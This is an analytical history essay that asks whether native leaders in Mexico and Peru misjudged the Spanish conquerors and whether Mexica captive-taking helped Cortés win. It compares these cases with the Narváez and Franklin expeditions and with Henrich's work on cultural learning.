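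People did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spanish translated as "god", but the word could also refer to a demon, or to a person who impersonated a deity in a ceremony. Díaz tells a story that makes little sense if it meant only "god". Cortés sent some local allies off with Heredia, an old musketeer who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, as a *teotl* who would kill the Mexica for them. Heredia went through the forest firing his musket into the air. Townsend thinks the locals saw the Spaniards as something like bizarre sorcerers, whose powers they might be able to turn against the Mexica.

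Both sides later had reasons to like the story. Sahagún's students came from the leading families of Tenochtitlan, whom people blamed for not having known that the Spaniards existed. A prophecy made the students' fathers and grandfathers look less ignorant. The story also flattered the Spanish. According to The New York Review of Books, Restall traces how later literature, plays and operas turned Moctezuma into a frightened, superstitious weakling. The people who had met him, including Cortés, described him as disciplined, thoughtful and very courteous.

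Some people were probably awed at first. Daniel cites Díaz's report that the people of Tabasco, on the Gulf coast, thought a horse and its rider were one animal. But the friar Motolinía, who heard similar stories in the 1520s, says people corrected this mistake within days.

### The rising of 1520

When Cortés went to the coast to deal with the rival expedition, he left about 80 Spaniards in Tenochtitlan under Pedro de Alvarado. Alvarado claimed to have discovered a plot. During a religious festival, his men blocked the four entrances to the main ceremonial courtyard and slaughtered the unarmed people inside. Estimates made decades later put the dead at between 8,000 and 10,000. The Mexica may have made the same mistake as Moctezuma by holding a festival without weapons near men who had carried out the massacre at Cholula. But they then besieged the garrison. In the American Historical Association's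 *Cortes Learns of Revolt in Tenochtitlan*, Cortés describes receiving a letter that reported attacks from all sides, fires and mines.

Cortés came back on 24 June with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalans. He met no resistance, because the Mexica had agreed to hide. In Lockhart's translation of chapter 22 of the codex, they watch from doorways and through holes they have made in the walls. The narrator says the Spaniards would have guessed what was coming if they had seen how many warriors were waiting. The Mexica attacked once Cortés was inside the palace. He could not fight his way out, and six days later, with almost no food and little gunpowder, he fled at night and lost most of his men.

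One of the Mexica's plans in those six days failed badly. Some of their best warriors dragged two great beams and several oak logs to the top of a temple to hurl down on the Spaniards. The Spaniards climbed after them in ranks, with gunners in front, then crossbowmen, then swordsmen. They pushed the logs aside with their shields and killed everyone at the top.

A worse failure came in July, when a large Mexica army caught the retreating Spaniards on open ground at Otumba and surrounded them, as it would have any other enemy. The Mexica had just beaten the Spaniards in the streets and on the causeways, but they had hardly any experience of fighting cavalry on a plain. Daniel describes how the Spanish infantry stayed close together while horsemen in groups of five charged back and forth through the Mexica ranks and killed their commanders. The Spaniards escaped to Tlaxcala.

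The Aztecs then left Cortés alone for months while he recovered and attacked their allies. Hassig points out that it was the farming season and that Tenochtitlan was in turmoil, so the delay was not necessarily negligence. The city had lost Moctezuma and about forty other kings and nobles of the surrounding cities, whom Hassig believes the Spaniards murdered before they fled. Then smallpox arrived in the autumn.

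### Tactics in the siege

Early in 1521 Cortés attacked several cities around the lake before besieging the capital. At Ixtlapalapan, which stood partly in the water, the defenders waited until the Spaniards were inside, then broke the dikes and flooded the city. Daniel reports that at Xochimilco warriors with improvised pikes stopped a cavalry charge on narrow ground by a bridge and pulled Cortés off his horse, and that his infantry and allies had to rescue him. Hassig counts both battles, and a third at Tlacopan, as Spanish defeats.

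The Mexica knew how to fight horses in tight spaces. They dug pits, made extra-long spears and used captured lances. In Lockhart's translation of chapter 31, a Spanish horseman runs his lance through a warrior from Tlatelolco, the city's northern part. The wounded man holds on to the lance while his companions wrench it away, pull the rider to the ground and kill him.

Aztec and Inca leaders never found an effective way to fight cavalry on open ground. European infantry did this by standing in a dense block with long pikes. Daniel quotes Hassig's explanation that the Mexica did not copy this because retraining their professional warriors would have taken a long time, and a dense block of men would have been an easier target for Spanish guns. So the Mexica may have understood the problem well and still had no good solution.

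The Mexica adapted to guns much faster. According to Lockhart's translation of chapter 30, once they had seen how guns and crossbows shot, they zigzagged instead of moving in straight lines. They threw themselves flat when they saw a cannon was about to fire. They also built walls across the roads, and the Spaniards needed four cannon shots to bring one down.

The Spaniards had to fill the gaps in the causeways to use their horses in the city, and the Mexica kept reopening the gaps. In a letter that Fitch (2004) reprints in *Cortes Explains Why Spaniards Cannot Stay in Tenochtitlan Overnight*, Cortés describes returning early one morning to stop them, but two of the three gaps were already as hard to cross as before. The fighting lasted from eight in the morning until one in the afternoon.

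The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* observes that the Mexica were not prepared for Cortés's brigantines. That was true at first, but they later planted stakes in the water, lured two of the ships among them and attacked from hidden canoes. According to Díaz, quoted in Hansley's (2020) *The Successful Aztec Ambush of 2 Spanish Patrol Ships*, they wounded everyone on board, killed one captain and captured the ship of another captain, who died three days later.

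The Mexica's greatest success in the siege, on 30 June 1521, depended on a Spanish mistake that Cortés had foreseen. A few days earlier, Alvarado had crossed a gap in a causeway more than sixty paces wide without filling it first. The Mexica drove his men back into the water and took three or four of them away to be sacrificed. In Fitch's *Mexicas Force Pedro de Alvarado to Retreat from the Marketplace*, Cortés says that he had warned Alvarado against this every day. He blames Alvarado's soldiers, who wanted to reach the market before Cortés's men did. Cortés went to reprimand Alvarado, but blamed him less after seeing how far he had advanced.

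Then Cortés's own men did the same thing. His account, in Fitch's *Mexicas Inflict Casualties on the Spaniards*, describes a gap in the causeway ten or twelve paces wide and at least ten feet deep, which the leading troops had filled with only wood and reeds. When he got there, they were already running back towards him and the water was full of drowning men. Canoes came up on both sides. The causeway was narrow and level with the water, and Cortés was sure the Mexica had made it that way on purpose. Several warriors got close enough to seize him, but one of his captains dragged him away.

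Cortés was defending himself to his king and had every reason to blame his subordinates. But the codex also describes a planned attack, with warriors crouching out of sight until the signal came. In Lockhart's translation of chapter 35, they captured 53 Spaniards, many of their allies and four horses. The same chapter describes famine in the city, where people were drinking salty water and eating lizards, straw, leather and ground-up adobe bricks. The ambush did not break the blockade, and the city fell six weeks later.

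### Atahualpa at Cajamarca

The evidence for Peru is thinner. Dyck reports Covey's warning that few contemporaries recorded the last days of Inca rule, and that Spaniards who had not taken part wrote most of the printed accounts.

Atahualpa knew that Pizarro was coming and that Pizarro's men had robbed and killed people on the coast. One of his nobles visited the Spaniards on their march, looked at their horses and swords, and apparently told Atahualpa that they were few and would be easy to capture. Atahualpa was camped outside the town of Cajamarca with tens of thousands of soldiers, and his generals had just won the civil war. He let Pizarro come up through mountain passes that a small force could have held.

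Some of the conquerors wrote that Atahualpa later admitted he had planned to seize the Spaniards, keep their horses for breeding, sacrifice some of the men and castrate others to guard his women. They may have invented this, since it makes their attack look like self-defence, but it is consistent with his decision not to stop the 168 men on the road. He had no reason to stop them if he expected to take them prisoner.

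On the afternoon of 16 November 1532, Atahualpa entered the square at Cajamarca on a litter, with several thousand attendants but without his army. He was displaying his rank, and he seems to have thought that the Spaniards would not dare to attack. A friar, Vicente de Valverde, told him to accept Christianity and handed him a religious book, which Atahualpa threw on the ground. At Pizarro's signal, the Spaniards fired their guns and charged out of hiding. They killed thousands of people before dark, lost no soldiers of their own and captured Atahualpa. They executed him even though he paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver.

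Atahualpa did not know that Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage twelve years earlier, or that Pizarro had come intending to do the same. Without that information, he must have thought that an attack by 168 men would be suicidal with his army camped nearby. Some of the Spaniards thought so too. Pedro Pizarro, a young relative of the commander, wrote that many of them wet themselves with fear while they waited.

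But ignorance is only a partial excuse. Atahualpa could easily have brought a few thousand armed men into the square, and he could have thought of this without knowing what had happened in Mexico. He was overconfident, as people who have just won a war often are. The disaster shows that a capable ruler can badly misjudge strangers, but it is poor evidence about how well he could reason, because he had just beaten his brother in a war that took a great deal of planning.

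### Manco Inca's rising

Manco Inca, the puppet emperor, had the experience with the Spaniards that Atahualpa lacked. He lived alongside them in Cuzco for more than two years, and they put him in chains and extorted gold from him. In April 1536 he asked Hernando Pizarro, Francisco's brother, to let him leave the city for a religious ceremony, and promised to bring back a life-sized gold statue. Hernando agreed, and Manco returned with an army instead.

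Spanish writers put that army at 100,000 or even 200,000 men, which can only have been a guess. Fewer than 200 Spaniards defended Cuzco, with several hundred or more native allies. The Incas set the city's thatched roofs alight with heated sling stones. They dug pits, flooded the fields to bog down the horses, and threw cords weighted with stones to tangle the horses' legs. They also held Sacsayhuaman, the fortress above the city, until the Spaniards stormed it after several days of fighting. During that fighting a stone killed Juan Pizarro, another of the brothers, who was not wearing a helmet because an earlier wound had left his jaw swollen.

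Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui had more success in the mountains. Francisco Pizarro sent several columns from Lima to relieve Cuzco, and Quizo destroyed them one after another. His men waited until a column was deep in a gorge, then blocked the way out and rolled boulders down the slopes. They killed well over a hundred Spaniards, many of them horsemen, and sent captured horses and weapons to Manco.

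When Hernando Pizarro attacked Manco at Ollantaytambo, a steep terraced stronghold in a valley northwest of Cuzco, the Incas threw stones down from the terraces and released water from prepared channels until it reached the horses' girths. Spanish accounts describe Manco on horseback with a lance, and some of his men using Spanish swords and shields. Hernando had to retreat in the dark.

The rising failed for several reasons. Manco waited for his whole army to assemble before attacking Cuzco, which gave the defenders time to prepare. Quizo had to cross a flat coastal plain to attack Lima, and the Spanish cavalry killed him and many of his officers. After a few months, many of the soldiers besieging Cuzco went home to plant their crops. Peoples who resented Inca rule fought for the Spanish. Ships brought reinforcements from Panama and elsewhere, and Cortés sent supplies from Mexico. In 1537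 a large Spanish force returned from an expedition to Chile. Manco withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where he and his sons ruled an independent Inca state until 1572.

Quizo's attack on Lima was probably a mistake, since the Incas already knew what horses could do on flat ground. But the reinforcements landed at the port, so leaving it alone would also have been dangerous. As with the Mexica and the pikes, it is hard to say what a more intelligent commander would have done.

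### Did they misjudge the Spanish?

Native leaders badly misjudged the Spanish in some of their decisions. Moctezuma had heard about Cholula, and Atahualpa could have brought guards. Even Manco, who knew the Spaniards as well as anyone, later sheltered several fugitives from their civil wars, who stabbed him to death during a game in the mid-1540s.

The Spanish leaders showed no better judgment. Alvarado's massacre started a war in Tenochtitlan, where he had 80 men. Cortés then led his army back into the city through empty streets, although he knew that the garrison was under siege. His soldiers later crossed an unfilled gap in a causeway, within days of seeing what had happened to Alvarado's men when they did the same. Hernando Pizarro released Manco Inca, the most valuable hostage in Peru, in exchange for the promise of a gold statue. Francisco Pizarro kept sending columns into the mountains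 before he knew what had happened to the earlier ones. In 1541 he heard that Spanish rivals were planning to murder him but took few precautions, and they broke into his house in Lima and killed him.

The main difference is that the Spaniards could recover from their mistakes. According to The New York Review of Books, Restall estimates that 2,600 to 3,000 Spaniards landed in Mexico during the war and about two thirds died. Cortés could carry on after losing most of an army in one night because ships kept bringing more men. Atahualpa's mistake led to his capture in a single afternoon, and a great deal in his empire depended on the emperor.

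One way to tell a lack of information from a lack of ability is to look at what people did once they had the information. Someone who reasons badly should keep making the same mistakes. The Mexica learned to dodge gunfire within days of the first street battles, and within a year they were trapping ships and cavalry. Manco's generals found a reliable way to destroy mounted columns. The Tlaxcalans may have learned fastest. Hassig thinks that after about three weeks of fighting they could have worn Cortés's army down completely, since he had lost more than 45 men and was nearly out of food. Instead they offered him an alliance, because they had noticed that Spanish weapons could break up a massed formation, which they had never managed to do to the Mexica. The plan was shrewd and it worked against Tenochtitlan, but they had no way of knowing how many more Spaniards would come.

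## Did Mesoamerican customs of war help the Spanish win?

The Mexica changed many of their tactics against the Spanish, but they were still taking prisoners for sacrifice in the last weeks of the siege. Some historians think this custom helped the Spanish win. In their account, Mexica warriors won rank by capturing enemies alive and fought by conventions they shared with their neighbours. The Spanish killed from a distance, massacred unarmed people and starved a city. If these historians are right, the Spanish won partly because of a Mexica custom, which wouldn't show that either side was more intelligent.

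According to Martin's *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire* (2022), Prescott and later writers such as Todorov and Hugh Thomas wrote that Mesoamerican customs of war helped the Spanish win. Martin thinks historians should drop this idea.

### Captives and rank

According to History Hit's *Captives and Conquest*, Mexica boys began formal training for war at fifteen and first went on campaign as porters. From the age of ten, a boy wore a long lock of hair at the back of his neck and could cut it off only after taking his first captive. The Codex Mendoza, a painted manuscript from about 1541, shows how a warrior's costume and cloak changed as he took two, three, four, and five or six captives. Isaac says in *Aztec Warfare* (1983) that taking captives was practically the only way for a commoner to enter the nobility, and also brought material rewards.

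A warrior had a part in the ritual and gained a trophy only if he captured an enemy rather than killing him in battle. *Aztecs* (Clendinnen, 1991) describes how priests killed the prisoner and people then carried the body to the captor's home temple and cut it up. The skull and scalp lock remained as the trophy.

Martin doubts that promotion depended so neatly on captives. The Codex Mendoza doesn't show real battles or explain how generals got their rank. The informants for the other main source, the Florentine Codex, were too young to have risen far before Tenochtitlan fell. It also reports that capturing even ten Huastecs, a people of the Gulf coast, earned no renown. Martin thinks this reflects contempt for the Huastecs rather than an actual rule, but it could easily have been both, since people often give less credit for beating opponents they despise. His better evidence is that the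 friar Diego Durán says warrior societies also accepted "brave deeds", and that scouts and spies earned rewards. Taking captives was probably the best-known way to rise, but not the only one.

### Clendinnen's argument

Clendinnen asked how a few hundred Spaniards could have won "so awesomely implausible a victory" (quoted in University of Warwick lecture notes). Her question leaves out Cortés's local allies. Cañizares-Esguerra, reviewing *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, counts her among the many historians who assumed that Cortés led the conquest.

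She writes that the Mexica met most new challenges with flexibility and inventiveness, but that "they could not compromise" on taking living opponents to offer to the gods. She calls this "possibly decisive" because a small number of Spaniards led each attack, and the Mexica repeatedly seized one of them, only for his companions to rescue him.

She also thinks the Mexica despised how the Spanish fought. They heard that the strangers mutilated envoys and rode into sleeping villages at dawn to kill people as they came out. They saw that Spaniards ran away without shame and used cannon and crossbows to avoid fighting hand to hand. By the end, she argues, the Mexica trusted the Spanish so little that negotiation was futile. When defeat was close, they sent out a great warrior in a ruler's quetzal feathers, armed with their war god's darts. They believed they would win if the darts struck twice.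 He seemed to take three captives before he leapt from a terrace and disappeared, though the Spanish accounts don't mention him.

Cortés was among the men the Mexica caught but failed to hold, once at Xochimilco and once on the causeway. Killing a man takes much less time than dragging him away through a battle, so a warrior who cared only about killing might well have killed Cortés.

These incidents are weaker evidence than they look. An enemy commander is worth taking alive under almost any customs, and Cortés and Pizarro each captured an emperor for that reason. We also can't tell what the warriors intended, because the accounts come from Spaniards, who would naturally remember a narrow escape. It isn't clear how much Cortés's death would have changed. If he had died at Xochimilco, before the siege began, his coalition might have broken up. But if Townsend is right that another expedition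 would soon have succeeded, his death would only have delayed the conquest.

The custom could have helped the Spanish only by saving men who would otherwise have been killed. A prisoner nobody rescued was as useless to Cortés as a dead man, and this was true of the Spaniards captured in the great ambush of the siege. Clendinnen gives no number for those who got away. But if Restall is right that about two thirds of the Spaniards who landed during the war died, the Mexica were evidently able to kill them.

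### The flower wars

People who think the Mexica fought mainly for captives often cite the "flower wars", a series of wars between the Aztec Empire and the independent states to its east, chiefly Tlaxcala and Huexotzinco, that recurred from about 1455 until the Spanish came. In the traditional account, both sides agreed to fight these wars to get victims for their temples and practice for their warriors. Tlacaelel, the most powerful adviser in Tenochtitlan, is said to have blamed a mid-fifteenth-century famine on a shortage of sacrifices and started the wars to ensure a supply of victims.

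Warriors who had spent their lives in arranged contests would have been badly prepared for an enemy like Cortés, but if the flower wars were real wars, the Mexica had decades of experience fighting a neighbour who was trying to destroy them.

Moctezuma told one of Cortés's captains that the Mexica had spared Tlaxcala to have somewhere to train, but the Tlaxcalans told the Spanish that they had survived by defending themselves stubbornly. Isaac sides with the Tlaxcalans in *The Aztec "Flowery War"*, also from 1983, arguing that the empire tried very hard to conquer its eastern neighbours and couldn't. Hassig thinks the wars were meant to wear the enemy down. The Mexica had more men, so they could keep Huexotzinco's army busy while they took over the surrounding land.

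Both explanations are more convincing than the story about the famine. Tlaxcala had good farmland and was close to the trade routes to the Gulf coast, so the Mexica had good reason to want it. They also once allied with Huexotzinco against Tlaxcala, which would be odd if they needed Huexotzinco as a source of victims.

Isaac describes a defeat that the Aztecs presented as a successful hunt for captives. In 1481 the new king, Tizoc, attacked the independent kingdom of Metztitlan. His young soldiers panicked and some wept. Veterans joined them to steady them, and together they took forty prisoners. The army lost 300 men, but its generals announced that they had achieved their objective and hurried home. If the Aztecs couldn't conquer Tlaxcala, they would have had the same motive to say that they had never wanted to.

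### Wars for tribute

Isaac's main evidence about other Aztec wars comes from chronicles of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, especially those of Durán and the Mexica historian Tezozomoc. They describe enormous slaughter. When the Aztecs invaded Michoacán, to the west, in 1478, Tezozomoc says that 400 of their 32,200 soldiers came back, and Durán says 3,100 of 24,000. Both imply that the rest died in battle rather than as sacrifices.

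Some rulers ordered their armies not to take prisoners. In a campaign near the Gulf coast under Ahuitzotl, who ruled before Moctezuma, the soldiers had orders to kill everyone. When the town offered tribute and the fighting stopped, the soldiers killed the captives they already held. Moctezuma ordered his army to kill everyone over fifty in two southern cities because he thought older people stirred up rebellions. Isaac found very few battles in which a ruler clearly told his men to avoid killing. One was the attack on Matlatzinco, whose people King Axayacatl wanted alive for his temple.

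Isaac thinks the rulers' main aim was tribute. Wars usually ended when the enemy's leaders offered to pay it. A town that submitted without a fight often got a lower rate of tribute, even though the Aztecs then took no prisoners there.

The numbers in these chronicles are unreliable. Durán wrote in 1581 and Tezozomoc in 1598, about a century after many of the events. Isaac notes that both apparently drew on the same lost chronicle, so where they agree they may be repeating one source. But both record orders to take captives as well as orders to kill, so the chroniclers don't seem to have been trying to prove Isaac's point.

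Isaac also concedes that the ordinary soldier doubtless saw war mainly as a chance to take captives, and that the rulers' orders often conflicted with what the soldiers wanted. Clendinnen's argument is about those soldiers, who could each want a prisoner even if the empire went to war for cotton and maize. Isaac refutes the claim that Aztec wars were fought for captives, but he leaves open whether a warrior who had seized a Spaniard would try to keep him alive.

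### How warriors fought

Martin first considers how many victims the temples needed. Durán claimed that priests killed 80,400 people at the dedication of the main temple in 1487, but his descriptions of the yearly festivals add up to only 250 to 300 victims a year in Tenochtitlan. The historian Caroline Dodds Pennock estimates 300 to 600. Archaeologists had found the remains of only 142 victims under Mexico City by 2011, and later found 445 skulls at the great skull rack. Many victims were women, children or slaves. Chemical analysis of the bones suggests that about half of the victims tested from the main temple had lived in the Valley of Mexico for at least ten years, so they were probably not soldiers recently captured in foreign battles.

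These figures show that the Mexica didn't need to plan their wars around sacrifice, but they are weak evidence of how much individual warriors wanted to take captives. The temples could have had all the victims they needed while thousands of young men had yet to take their first captive.

Martin's points about weapons and formations are more relevant. Mexica warriors charged in close ranks, which makes it hard to stop and tie somebody up. The archaeologist Marco Cervera Obregón tried a replica of their obsidian-edged sword on a pig carcass and found that it cut flesh very well but didn't cut through bone. Hassig thinks these swords grew larger over the centuries, up to a two-handed version as long as a man, which nobody would design for taking prisoners. The Mexica also used darts, arrows and slings, so they too killed at a distance.

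Cervera Obregón (2016) considers Hassig's work on Mexica warfare the most influential, but not definitive. In Hassig's account, generals opened with missiles and a massed charge. If that failed, they tried to outflank the enemy and make them flee. Warriors could take captives during the pursuit. Martin says first-time warriors joined the battle only once the enemy was fleeing.

This fits most of the evidence. Mexica armies fought to win, and their soldiers took prisoners when they could. They could do both against a neighbouring army that broke and ran. The Spanish usually stayed close together with horsemen nearby, so a warrior who got hold of one was still in the middle of a fight. The custom probably saved some Spaniards, and Martin goes too far in dismissing it altogether, but there is no good reason to think it decided the war.

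Clendinnen also contrasts the two ways of fighting too sharply. *Canibalismo, masacres y esclavismo en las campañas cortesianas* (Espino López 2021) studies the massacres and enslavement that Cortés and his allies used to weaken the empire before the siege. The Mexica would have hated this, but they can't have found it incomprehensible, because their own armies had burned towns and killed the inhabitants. They had also nearly starved Cortés out of his quarters in June 1520.

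### The test of Peru

Inca armies did not organise their wars around taking captives for sacrifice. Restall writes, in a passage of *Seven Myths* quoted in the study notes *7 myths of the spanish conquest 3*, that the argument about customs of war applies most to the Mexica, less to the Maya and "very little to Andeans". The Spanish still conquered the Inca Empire, so they could defeat a large American empire without help from this custom.

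The war in Peru can't show how much the custom mattered in Mexico, because the two wars differed in too many other ways. Pizarro, for instance, arrived during a civil war. But Manco Inca's rising gives some idea of what the Mexica might have gained by killing every Spaniard they caught. His general Quizo Yupanqui wiped out whole columns, but more Spaniards came and the rising failed.

The siege of Tenochtitlan allows a similar test within Mexico. Most of the besiegers came from the same region as the Mexica, and human sacrifice was common there. The friar Motolinía praised the Tlaxcalans for their boldness in killing enemies and taking prisoners. Most of the men on both sides were therefore familiar with their enemy's customs, and a custom that Tlaxcala shared with the Mexica can't explain why Tlaxcala's side won.

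Restall suggests that native peoples in both empires were quicker to compromise and to look for ways of avoiding a long war because they could lose their families and houses. The Spanish were far from home and had only their own lives to lose. He thinks Spaniards fighting at home would have had to plan around planting and harvest, as native peoples did.

### A mismatch of customs

The Mexica promoted warriors for taking captives, which made sense in the wars they were used to because a living prisoner is harder to fake than a claimed kill. Letting a town buy peace with tribute also saved lives and money on both sides. Customs like these work because each side knows roughly what the other will do.

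The Spanish didn't know the conventions and had no reason to keep them. Clendinnen gives an example from before the fighting, when Moctezuma sent Cortés a gold disc the size of a cartwheel and an even bigger silver one. She thinks he was asserting his superiority by displaying wealth that no guest could match. Cortés took the gifts as submission or a bribe, and sent back three shirts and a cup. Both men interpreted the exchange sensibly by the customs they had grown up with.

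This kind of advantage differs from a gap in technology or intelligence. A steel sword is better than a wooden one against almost anybody, but a custom can be good against one enemy and bad against another. The Spanish custom of seizing the ruler worked very well against empires that depended on one man. It would have been much less useful against the Mapuche, who had no emperor. Cortés brought the custom from the Caribbean, so he also had an advantage in experience, but he was lucky that the custom suited Mexico.

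Keeping a harmful custom could still be a failure of reasoning if people had seen the harm and could easily have stopped. But the Mexica did not always insist on capturing enemies alive, since they killed Spaniards on the causeways in 1520. Martin adds that they armoured their canoes against guns and crossbows and turned captured swords into pikes.

The Mexica went on sacrificing prisoners long after they had learned how the Spanish fought. The Florentine Codex chapter reprinted in the American Historical Association's *Mexica Capture and Sacrifice Spaniards and Their Horses* says that they took captives "once again" and offered them to their gods. But by then the practice also had a military use. Many of Cortés's allies left him after the Mexica sacrificed captured Spaniards. A commander who told his men to kill every Spaniard on the spot would have given up the public sacrifices that seem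 to have frightened those allies away.

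## What happens when the same minds have different knowledge?

The Spanish won in Mexico and Peru but often did badly elsewhere in the Americas. This is evidence against the idea that they won because they had better minds, since they would have had the same advantage everywhere they went. In 1528 about 300 men marched into Florida with horses, armour and crossbows, and only four of them ever reached Mexico. Cases like this help separate the effects of intelligence from those of knowledge, because people reason about as well in one country as in another, while what they know may be very useful in one and almost useless in the other.

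### Narváez in Florida

In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. According to the historian Chipman in *Alvar Nunez Cabeza de Vaca*, Narváez had four or five times as many men, but Cortés defeated him in a brief skirmish in which Narváez lost his right eye. In 1526 the king gave Narváez the right to settle "Florida", which then meant the whole Gulf coast from the peninsula to the Pánuco River in Mexico.

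The main source for what followed is *Account of Cabeza de Vaca*, which the expedition's treasurer, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, published in 1542. He wrote it for the king and had good reason to make himself look good. In his telling, he warned Narváez against the expedition's worst decision.

About 600 men left Spain in June 1527. More than 140 deserted in Santo Domingo, and a hurricane in Cuba killed sixty. About 400 landed in Florida in April 1528 with 42 surviving horses. The pilots were lost and thought the Pánuco was ten or fifteen leagues away, or less than fifty miles. Chipman puts even the River of Palms, which is nearer, at more than 1,500 miles along the coast. On 1 May Narváez sent the ships, which he never saw again, to find a harbour, and marched inland with 300 men, each carrying two pounds of biscuit and half a pound of bacon.

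Narváez and his men met nobody for fifteen days and ate palmettos. After that they lived mostly on maize from the villages they came to. Captives had told them of gold at a place called Apalachen, which turned out to be a village of forty small straw houses. Narváez held a chief hostage, a tactic that had worked in Mexico, but the chief's people attacked the next day and set fire to the Spaniards' lodgings. Archers shot from lagoons and from behind fallen trees, where horses couldn't follow, so Narváez had to order his horsemen to dismount. Arrows had rarely got through metal armour in Mexico, but archers in Florida killed ten men in plain view of the camp, including several in good armour.

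By August a third of the men were dangerously ill, and the group decided to leave by sea, although no one knew how to build a ship. One man offered to make bellows out of wood and deerskin. They turned their stirrups, spurs and crossbows into nails, saws and axes, twisted rope from horsehair, made sails from their shirts and ate the horses. A Greek made pitch from pine trees. In less than seven weeks they had five boats, which carried 242 men.

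The men's improvising was impressive, but it drew on what they had learned in Europe, including what nails, bellows and pitch were for. Some of it failed. The water bags they made from the skin of the horses' legs soon rotted, and five men died after drinking seawater.

In November 1528 two of the boats ran ashore on an island off Texas with about eighty men. The islanders wept at the sight of the men, carried them to their houses and fed them fish and roots. Then it became so cold that nobody could fish or dig, and soon only fifteen of the eighty were alive. Five men camping apart from the rest ate one another until one was left. Narváez drifted out to sea one night in his boat and disappeared.

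Food was scarce on the island, and the islanders also went for days without eating. Half of them died of a stomach illness that winter. Some blamed the Spaniards for the illness and wanted to kill them. One islander objected that if the Spaniards had so much power, they wouldn't have let so many of their own people die. Cabeza de Vaca owed his life to this argument, but elsewhere in his account he describes the islanders as "devoid of reason".

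His own fortunes changed as he learned how to live there. For more than a year he pulled roots out of the water for people who treated him badly, until his fingers bled at the touch of a straw. Then he moved inland and became a trader. Constant warfare kept the local peoples from travelling, so they asked him to travel for them. He carried shells inland and brought back hides, red ochre and flint, and people fed him wherever he went. He later escaped west with Andrés Dorantes, Alonso del Castillo and Estevanico, an African whom Dorantes held as a slave. The four men had learned to treat the sick by breathing on them and praying, and hundreds of people escorted them from place to place. In 1536 they met Spanish slave raiders in north-western Mexico, and they went on to Mexico City, where Cortés gave them clothes.

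Narváez's men were much like Cortés's, and some had already been to Mexico. But besides lacking local knowledge, they had no interpreter, hardly any food and, after the wrecks, no clothes. The places they passed through also had no empire with a capital and stores of tribute that they could take over. Narváez may also have been a worse commander than Cortés, though that would only be a difference between two people from the same society. Still, the expedition refutes the idea that a few hundred Europeans with steel and horses could succeed wherever they landed.

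### Franklin in the Arctic

Sir John Franklin's expedition is closer to a controlled comparison, because a later party went to the same place and survived. According to *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, 128 officers and men sailed into the Canadian Arctic under him in 1845 to look for a north-west passage. Ice trapped their two ships off King William Island in September 1846. In April 1848 the remaining 105 abandoned the ships and walked south, and all of them died.

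Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural niche* (2011) that the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived around the island for almost a thousand years. Their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

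But Amundsen had only six men with him, and Netsilik groups were small too. Hunting seals at their breathing holes might never have fed 105 sailors, however skilled they were. An article in the CMOS Bulletin also notes that far more of Franklin's men died in the third year than on comparable expeditions, including some that stayed in the Arctic longer. If the other crews knew no more about living off the land than Franklin's did, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Lead poisoning was once a popular explanation, but the article reports that researchers have since found high lead levels in Royal Navy sailors elsewhere too.

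In *Humans' capacity for culture is the key to our success* (Maclean's), Henrich says that Franklin wouldn't consult the Inuit because he thought they were ignorant savages. If so, prejudice contributed to his men's deaths as much as lack of knowledge did. But Franklin died in June 1847, ten months before his men left the ships, and they could have asked the Inuit for help without him.

### Henrich's explanation

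Boyd and colleagues describe a cleaner case among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered the tools and badly needed them, since the local streams were full of fish they couldn't catch efficiently, but for about forty years nobody managed to reinvent them. Around 1862, Inuit who knew how to make them arrived from Baffin Island. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their population grew. The main thing that had changed was their knowledge, since they were the same people living in the same place.

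Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, thinks such cases explain why humans have been so successful. People copy one another, especially those who seem skilled or successful. Sometimes someone makes a small improvement, by insight or accident, and others copy that too. After enough generations, a community has tools and habits that none of its members could have invented alone. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by the same three authors, summarises the idea as "People don't invent complex tools, populations do."

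People who benefit from a practice often don't know why it works. *The Secret of Our Success*, a magazine article about Henrich (Holmes, 2016), gives the example of manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil it, then let it stand for two days. Few of them have seen anyone poisoned, because nobody skips the steps. A clever newcomer who saw no point in the two-day wait might skip it and slowly poison his family.

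Henrich and his co-authors argue against psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think humans can live almost anywhere because they are good at reasoning about cause and effect, and so can devise traps, tools and medicines to suit wherever they are. They also think that learning from others means this takes less effort. Narváez's boats fit that theory fairly well, since the men designed them to suit materials they had never built with before. The Polar Inuit fit Henrich's theory better, because they went forty years without bows, which would be surprising if people could work out how to make one when they needed it.

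### Children and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested whether humans are better than other apes at everything or mainly at learning from others. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution that somebody had just demonstrated, following a person's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

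On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and each ape species only about a third. The difference was especially large in copying a demonstrated solution, which most of the children could do and most of the apes could not. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outscored the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too.

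The children were toddlers, though, while many of the apes were several years older. Human adults would have done far better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks as well. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children with the social tasks. So the experiment is good evidence that humans are ahead in social learning from an early age, but it doesn't show that adult humans reason no better than chimpanzees. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but that this isn't enough to explain how humans came to live almost everywhere.

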